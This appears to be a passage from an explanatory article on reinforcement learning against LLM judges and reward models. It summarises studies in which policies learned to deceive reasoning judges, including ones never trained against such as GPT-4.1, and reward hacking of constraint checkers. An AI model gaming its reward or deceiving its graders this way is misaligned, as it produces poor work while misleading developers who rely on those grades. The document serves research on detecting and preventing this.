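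Each judge then supplied the reward for training three policies: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The algorithm was GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which does without PPO's value model. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of answers, in this case eight, and the judge grades them all. Each answer's advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

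where $r_i$ is its grade, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. For the grade, Liu and colleagues used the average of the possible grades weighted by the judge's probabilities, as in direct RLAIF.

The policies trained for up to 1,200 steps on prompts the judges hadn't seen. This took about five days on 32 GPUs, with another 32 to run a reasoning judge. In preliminary runs, policies had learned to write answers designed to manipulate the judge, so the researchers added a rule to the judge's prompt that such answers should count as very poor.

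### Two ways to fail

Policies trained with non-reasoning judges over-optimised. Most eventually got the highest possible grade, 9, from the judge they trained against, while the gold judge's grades rose at first and then fell steeply. A larger judge delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak, but even the largest, with 14 billion parameters, didn't prevent it. Liu and colleagues also tried a KL penalty at four strengths with that judge and the Llama policy, and none prevented the fall.

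Policies trained with the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges seemed to do much better. The gold judge's grades rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps, then quickly, and didn't fall. A developer who saw only these grades would conclude that reasoning had solved the problem.

Liu and colleagues read more than 100 answers from the Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. The policy had learned to consistently deceive the judge instead of doing what the user asked. Its answers also deceived the gold judge, which it had never trained against. Rewriting the gold judge's prompt to warn about this trick didn't help.

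The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge from outside the experiment. GPT-4.1 judges Arena-Hard-V2, a newer version of Arena-Hard, and on its creative-writing prompts the Llama policy scored 89.6%, above Gemini 2.5 at 85.2% and just below OpenAI's o3 at 92.4%. These scores would have made a policy that deceives judges look like one of the best writers available. The policy scored a lower 39.1% on the benchmark's harder technical prompts, and the policies built on the two Qwen models didn't score as high as the Llama policy.

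Comparing answers in pairs did not prevent deception. In another run, an 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge compared the eight answers in each group with one another, and each answer's reward was the share of the others that it beat. Training took about six times as long as with grades. The resulting Llama policy also relied on deception, and it scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the harder prompts, almost level with o3 on both.

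The two kinds of failure are equally bad for users, but the deception is worse for developers, because they often check for over-optimisation using a stronger model's grades, and here those grades kept rising. The slow gains of the first several hundred steps may have been real, in which case stopping early would help, but developers would need people to read the answers to know when to stop.

### Why agreement on a test set hid the difference

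Before training any policies, Liu and colleagues measured how closely each judge's grades matched the gold judge's on 738 examples. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 100 when two graders always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance.

| Judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Gold judge's grades for the trained policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
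| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics from the gold judge | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning | 89.3 | Kept rising |
| 4B, reasoning, no imitation stage | 85.1 | Over-optimised |
| 8B, reasoning, no imitation stage | 86.0 | Over-optimised |

The judge with the best agreement received a rubric for each prompt, and training against it led to ordinary over-optimisation. The 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge had lower agreement, but policies trained against it kept scoring well with the gold judge.

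One reason is that the test examples came from the same collection as the judges' training data, so they were ordinary answers from other language models. As with reward models, such a test can easily miss a rare kind of answer that the judge badly overrates, which the policy then learns to give often.

An agreement score also doesn't show which mistakes a judge makes. The reasoning judges had learned to reason like the gold judge, so they probably picked up its weaknesses as well as its standards. A policy that exploited a shared weakness would get undeserved high grades from both. The non-reasoning judges learned only from the grades, so they probably had more weaknesses that the gold judge didn't share, and the gold judge still gave low grades to a policy that exploited those.

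The last two rows of the table fit this explanation. Those judges reasoned but were trained without the gold judge's reasoning, and the policies trained against them over-optimised in the ordinary way. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that detailed supervision of a judge's reasoning is essential. That may be right, but the experiment can't distinguish a judge that has learned better standards from one that makes the same mistakes as the gold judge used to check it.

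Longer reasoning had a similar effect. With about 43 tokens of reasoning per answer, an 8-billion-parameter judge reached an agreement of 79.9, and the policies trained against it over-optimised badly. Policies did better with about 200 tokens and best with about 980, according to the gold judge. But since deception can raise the gold judge's grades, these results don't establish that people would prefer the policies trained with longer reasoning.

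Mathematics shows the gap between agreement and training value more clearly, because the answers are right or wrong. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* tested three checkers that judge whether a policy's answer is equivalent to a reference answer. The test used 168 human-labeled cases on which a rule-based program and OpenAI's o3 disagreed. Each checker then supplied the rewards for training the same model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on problems whose answers are objects such as matrices and equations.

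| Checker | Agreement with people on disputed cases | Policy's average score after training |
|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 13.3 |
| Rule-based program | 6.0% | 16.3 |
| Small verifier fine-tuned for the task | 82.7% | 9.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, off the shelf | 95.2% | 31.8 |

The off-the-shelf judge was by far the best, which supports the critics. But the fine-tuned verifier made the policy worse than no training at all, even though it agreed with people far more often than the program did. The disputed cases exaggerate the program's weakness, because they exclude every case where the program and o3 agreed. The verifier also approved wrong answers, which is dangerous because a policy can learn to produce more of them. In the test, about 17% of the answers it approved were wrong.

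### What the experiment says about reward models

Liu and colleagues don't directly compare LLM judges with scalar reward models, and they use the term "LLM-judge" for both. Their non-reasoning judges are close to scalar reward models because they gave the policy a single number without writing anything first. However, those judges were trained on grades, while a Bradley–Terry reward model is trained on comparisons. The experiment is therefore a better test of whether a judge should reason than of whether a judge should replace a reward model.

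Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned nearly all the judges on one model's grades, whereas critics often have an off-the-shelf judge in mind. One run came closer to that by using Qwen3-4B as a reasoning judge without fine-tuning. Its grades for the policies rose quickly, but the gold judge's grades showed only limited improvement. Qwen3-4B is a weak judge with only 4 billion parameters, so this result is little evidence about the strongest judges. The better evidence comes from gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1, both used off the shelf in this experiment. If a policy can deceive them without being trained against either, training against them directly is unlikely to be safe.

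The gold judge is itself a model, and no panel of people rated the policies. In Gao and colleagues' design, any drop in the gold score counts as a loss of true quality. But the score is no longer a reliable measure of quality once a policy can deceive the gold judge, so the experiment can't rank the policies by how much people would like them. It does show that a policy with 8 billion parameters can learn to manipulate much stronger judges, given enough training.

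Milder optimisation against a judge can still be useful. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had a judge pick the best of several answers that a fixed policy gave to medical and scientific questions. Compared with taking a single answer, this raised the average score by 7.8 points when the judge picked from 4 answers and by 17.2 points when it picked from 40. The gains show no sign of over-optimisation, although picking from 40 answers is much weaker optimisation than 1,200 steps of reinforcement learning. Another language model, GPT-OSS-120B, gave the final scores, using the same rubrics as the judge.

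### Tied grades

A judge can also be accurate and still teach a policy very little. Zhang and colleagues study this with GRPO, which learns only from differences in reward within a group of answers. In their example, a judge gives six of eight answers a reward of 0.8, one 0.6 and one 0.

Eight answers make 28 pairs, and 15 of those pairs (53.6%) are ties between the six answers that scored 0.8. The average reward is 0.675 and the standard deviation is 0.263, so each tied answer has an advantage of 0.47, the answer that scored 0.6 has −0.28, and the answer that scored 0 has −2.56. The policy learns to avoid the worst answer, but training reinforces the six tied answers equally, even if a person would find one much better.

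If all eight answers had received 0.8, every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the prompt, even if 0.8 were the right grade for the typical answer.

Asking the judge for finer grades can reduce ties. Zhang and colleagues compared having the judge mark each rubric criterion true or false with having it rate each one from 0 to 10. They trained two small policies with each of two judges and tested them on four sets of questions, for 16 comparisons. The 0-to-10 ratings reduced ties in every setting and led to the better policy in 10 of the 16 comparisons, including seven of the eight with the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-20B.

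Yet with that judge, the ratings were less accurate than the true-or-false verdicts. Zhang and colleagues conclude that higher-quality judgments aren't always more useful for training. The evidence is suggestive at best. Many differences between the policies are no larger than the variation between repeated runs. The researchers also measured accuracy differently for the two formats, because a rating, unlike a true-or-false verdict, can be partly right.

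Their other results suggest that ties may matter less than the example implies. They trained one policy, Qwen3-1.7B, on medical questions with GPT-OSS-20B as the judge. When the judge explained itself before each verdict, all the answers tied in 6.2% of the groups. When it gave only the verdict, they tied in 38.8%, so more than a third of the groups gave the policy no training signal. But the two versions of the policy scored almost the same, with 0.261 and 0.262 on one medical test and 0.321 and 0.323 on the other. Ties waste computation, but they may not harm the policy if it has enough other prompts to learn from.

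Finer grades can also cause a problem, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. If seven answers receive 0.80 and one receives 0.81, the last one has an advantage of 2.65, about the same magnitude as for the answer that received 0 in the example. A difference that small could easily be noise, but the policy would learn from it as if it were important.

Unexpectedly, judges that gave a verdict before explaining it produced the best policy in 12 of the 16 comparisons, ahead of judges that explained first. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge's mistaken explanation can lead it to the wrong verdict. If so, the format that works best for training weakens one of the critics' arguments, because an explanation written after the verdict can't be the reason for it.

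### A judge against another signal

A policy can also exploit a reward that involves no judgement. Developers use programs to check constraints such as a word limit, and use the results as rewards. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) shows that a program that checks only the constraint can give full marks to a poor answer. DeepSeek V4 Pro explained a topic well when the prompt had no constraint, but when the prompt also required exactly five numbers, its answer was little more than five digits.

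Training on such checks makes the problem worse. Across five small models, it raised the share of constraints satisfied from 27% to 45%, but the average quality of the answers, as graded by GPT-5.6 Sol on a scale of 1 to 10, fell from 4.5 to 3.0. Yoon and colleagues tried to fix this by adding 0.1 to the reward when an LLM judge graded an answer above that judge's average.

They compared this with a bonus that needs no judge. It uses the frozen starting policy to measure how probable an answer is when the prompt contains only the request, without the constraint. An answer like five bare digits is very improbable. The answer earns the bonus if its average log-probability per token falls between two reference points:

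$$\ell_0 \le \ell(y) \le \ell_1$$

The lower limit $\ell_0$ comes from the starting policy's answer to the full prompt, and the upper limit $\ell_1$ from its answer to the request alone. An answer below $\ell_0$ keeps its reward from the program but gets no bonus, and an answer above $\ell_1$ gets no reward at all.

| Starting policy and source of the bonus | Constraints satisfied | Quality (1–10) |
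|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B, probability | 29.8% | 5.23 |
| Tülu 3 8B, policy as its own judge | 28.1% | 4.64 |
| Tülu 3 8B, stronger judge | 26.9% | 5.43 |
| Qwen3-4B, probability | 43.3% | 4.95 |
| Qwen3-4B, policy as its own judge | 39.3% | 5.23 |
| Qwen3-4B, stronger judge | 41.0% | 5.32 |

The probability bonus did best on 10 of 11 measures for Tülu 3 and on 7 of 11 for Qwen3, including several tests of more general instruction following. The stronger judge, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, did best on quality for both policies. This comparison favours the judges, because the final grader used the same prompt as they did during training.

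The probability bonus works only because of its limits. When Yoon and colleagues rewarded more probable answers without those limits, a 1.7-billion-parameter policy learned to repeat itself. Its answers grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, and their quality score fell from 3.98 to 1.91. The upper limit stops the policy from gaining reward by raising the score past the cap, and developers could try capping the score from a judge or reward model too. The judges' bonus in this experiment was also capped, at a small fraction of the total reward, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when a judge supplies the whole reward.

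### Calling a judge only when the reward model is uncertain

Developers can use a reward model for some answers and an LLM judge for others. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu et al., NeurIPS 2025) does this with a reward model that is much cheaper to run than the judge. The reward model compares answers in pairs and estimates the uncertainty of each comparison. The method sends the uncertain pairs to the judge and uses the reward model's result for the rest. At the same cost, this was more accurate on reward-model benchmarks than sending random pairs to the judge, and it also improved the policies.

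An invented example shows why. Suppose the reward model is confident about 80% of pairs, and it and the judge are each right on 90% of those. On the remaining 20%, the reward model is right 55% of the time and the judge 75%. The reward model alone is right on 83% of all pairs. Sending the uncertain pairs to the judge raises this to 87%, the same accuracy as using the judge for every pair, with a fifth of the judge calls. Sending a random fifth of the pairs raises it to only 83.8%.

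This helps with answers unlike those the reward model was trained on, so it addresses much of the staleness problem. It doesn't help when the reward model overrates an answer with high confidence, because that answer never goes to the judge. It also doesn't protect against answers that mislead the judge.

### Training the judge alongside the policy

Developers can also keep updating the judge as the policy changes, which in principle lets them correct a weakness once the policy has started to exploit it. Liu and colleagues recommend similar measures, including training judges on manipulative answers, revising the judges' prompts and rubrics, and combining several judges. Combining judges may not be enough, since the deception in their experiment worked on both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1.

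An updated judge needs a source of correction that the policy can't influence. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, the policy and the judge are the same model, so the judge changes whenever the policy does. If the model starts to overrate a certain style, it also starts to write in that style, and nothing in the procedure corrects it. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2* report (2025) describes a partial solution. Its model judges its own answers by comparing them in pairs against rubrics, and training keeps updating the judge on the policy's latest answers to problems that a program can check. This gives the judge outside evidence only on those problems, so it may not improve judgments of answers that a program can't check, such as condolence letters.

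In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Meta's researchers train the judge on the policy's own answers before the policy trains against it. They report that this worked better than training the judge on other models' answers, and that the resulting policies did better than those trained with scalar reward models, including on open-ended instructions. But they don't update the judge during the policy's training, so it can still become outdated as the policy changes.

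Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Grad2Reward*, argue for keeping the judge fixed throughout training so that its feedback stays consistent. Their judge is a frozen copy of the starting policy. They also argue that a policy can improve by learning from its own judgement, because language models are often better at recognising good answers than at writing them.

Their method gets more information out of each verdict. It measures how strongly each token in an answer influenced the judge's decision and divides the reward among the tokens in proportion. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the policy, this raised the score on a test of research questions from 65.9 to 68.9, compared with giving every token the same credit. The method helps the policy learn faster from the judge, but each answer's total reward stays the same, so an answer that the judge overrates is still overrated.

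### What developers use

Published recipes from 2025 combine these methods, using different ones for different tasks. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* describes three sources of reward. Programs check answers that a rule can grade, because precise rules are hard to exploit. Where a reference answer exists, an off-the-shelf judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, compares the response with it, because a strict rule would reject correct answers in an unexpected form. For everything else, Alibaba uses a scalar reward model trained on human preferences, which can score responses to any kind of request and makes the trained model more engaging and helpful.

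DeepSeek's reports suggest a move from scalar reward models to LLM judges. For R1, its reasoning model from January 2025, DeepSeek trained reward models for helpfulness and safety. It used the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final training stage, because longer training against them led to reward hacking. For general tasks in DeepSeek-V3.2, released that December, it used a generative reward model with a separate rubric for each prompt. Moonshot also used rubrics for open-ended requests, where no program can check the answer.

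OpenAI has published less about its methods, although Liu and colleagues cite its work on using reasoning models as judges in safety training.

Adding more kinds of reward doesn't guarantee a better balance between them. Olmo 3's developers trained it with DPO and then with reinforcement learning on a mixture of tasks, including following constraints that programs can check. Yoon and colleagues compared three pairs of Olmo 3 models from before and after the reinforcement learning. In every pair, the later model satisfied more constraints but gave worse answers to the underlying requests.
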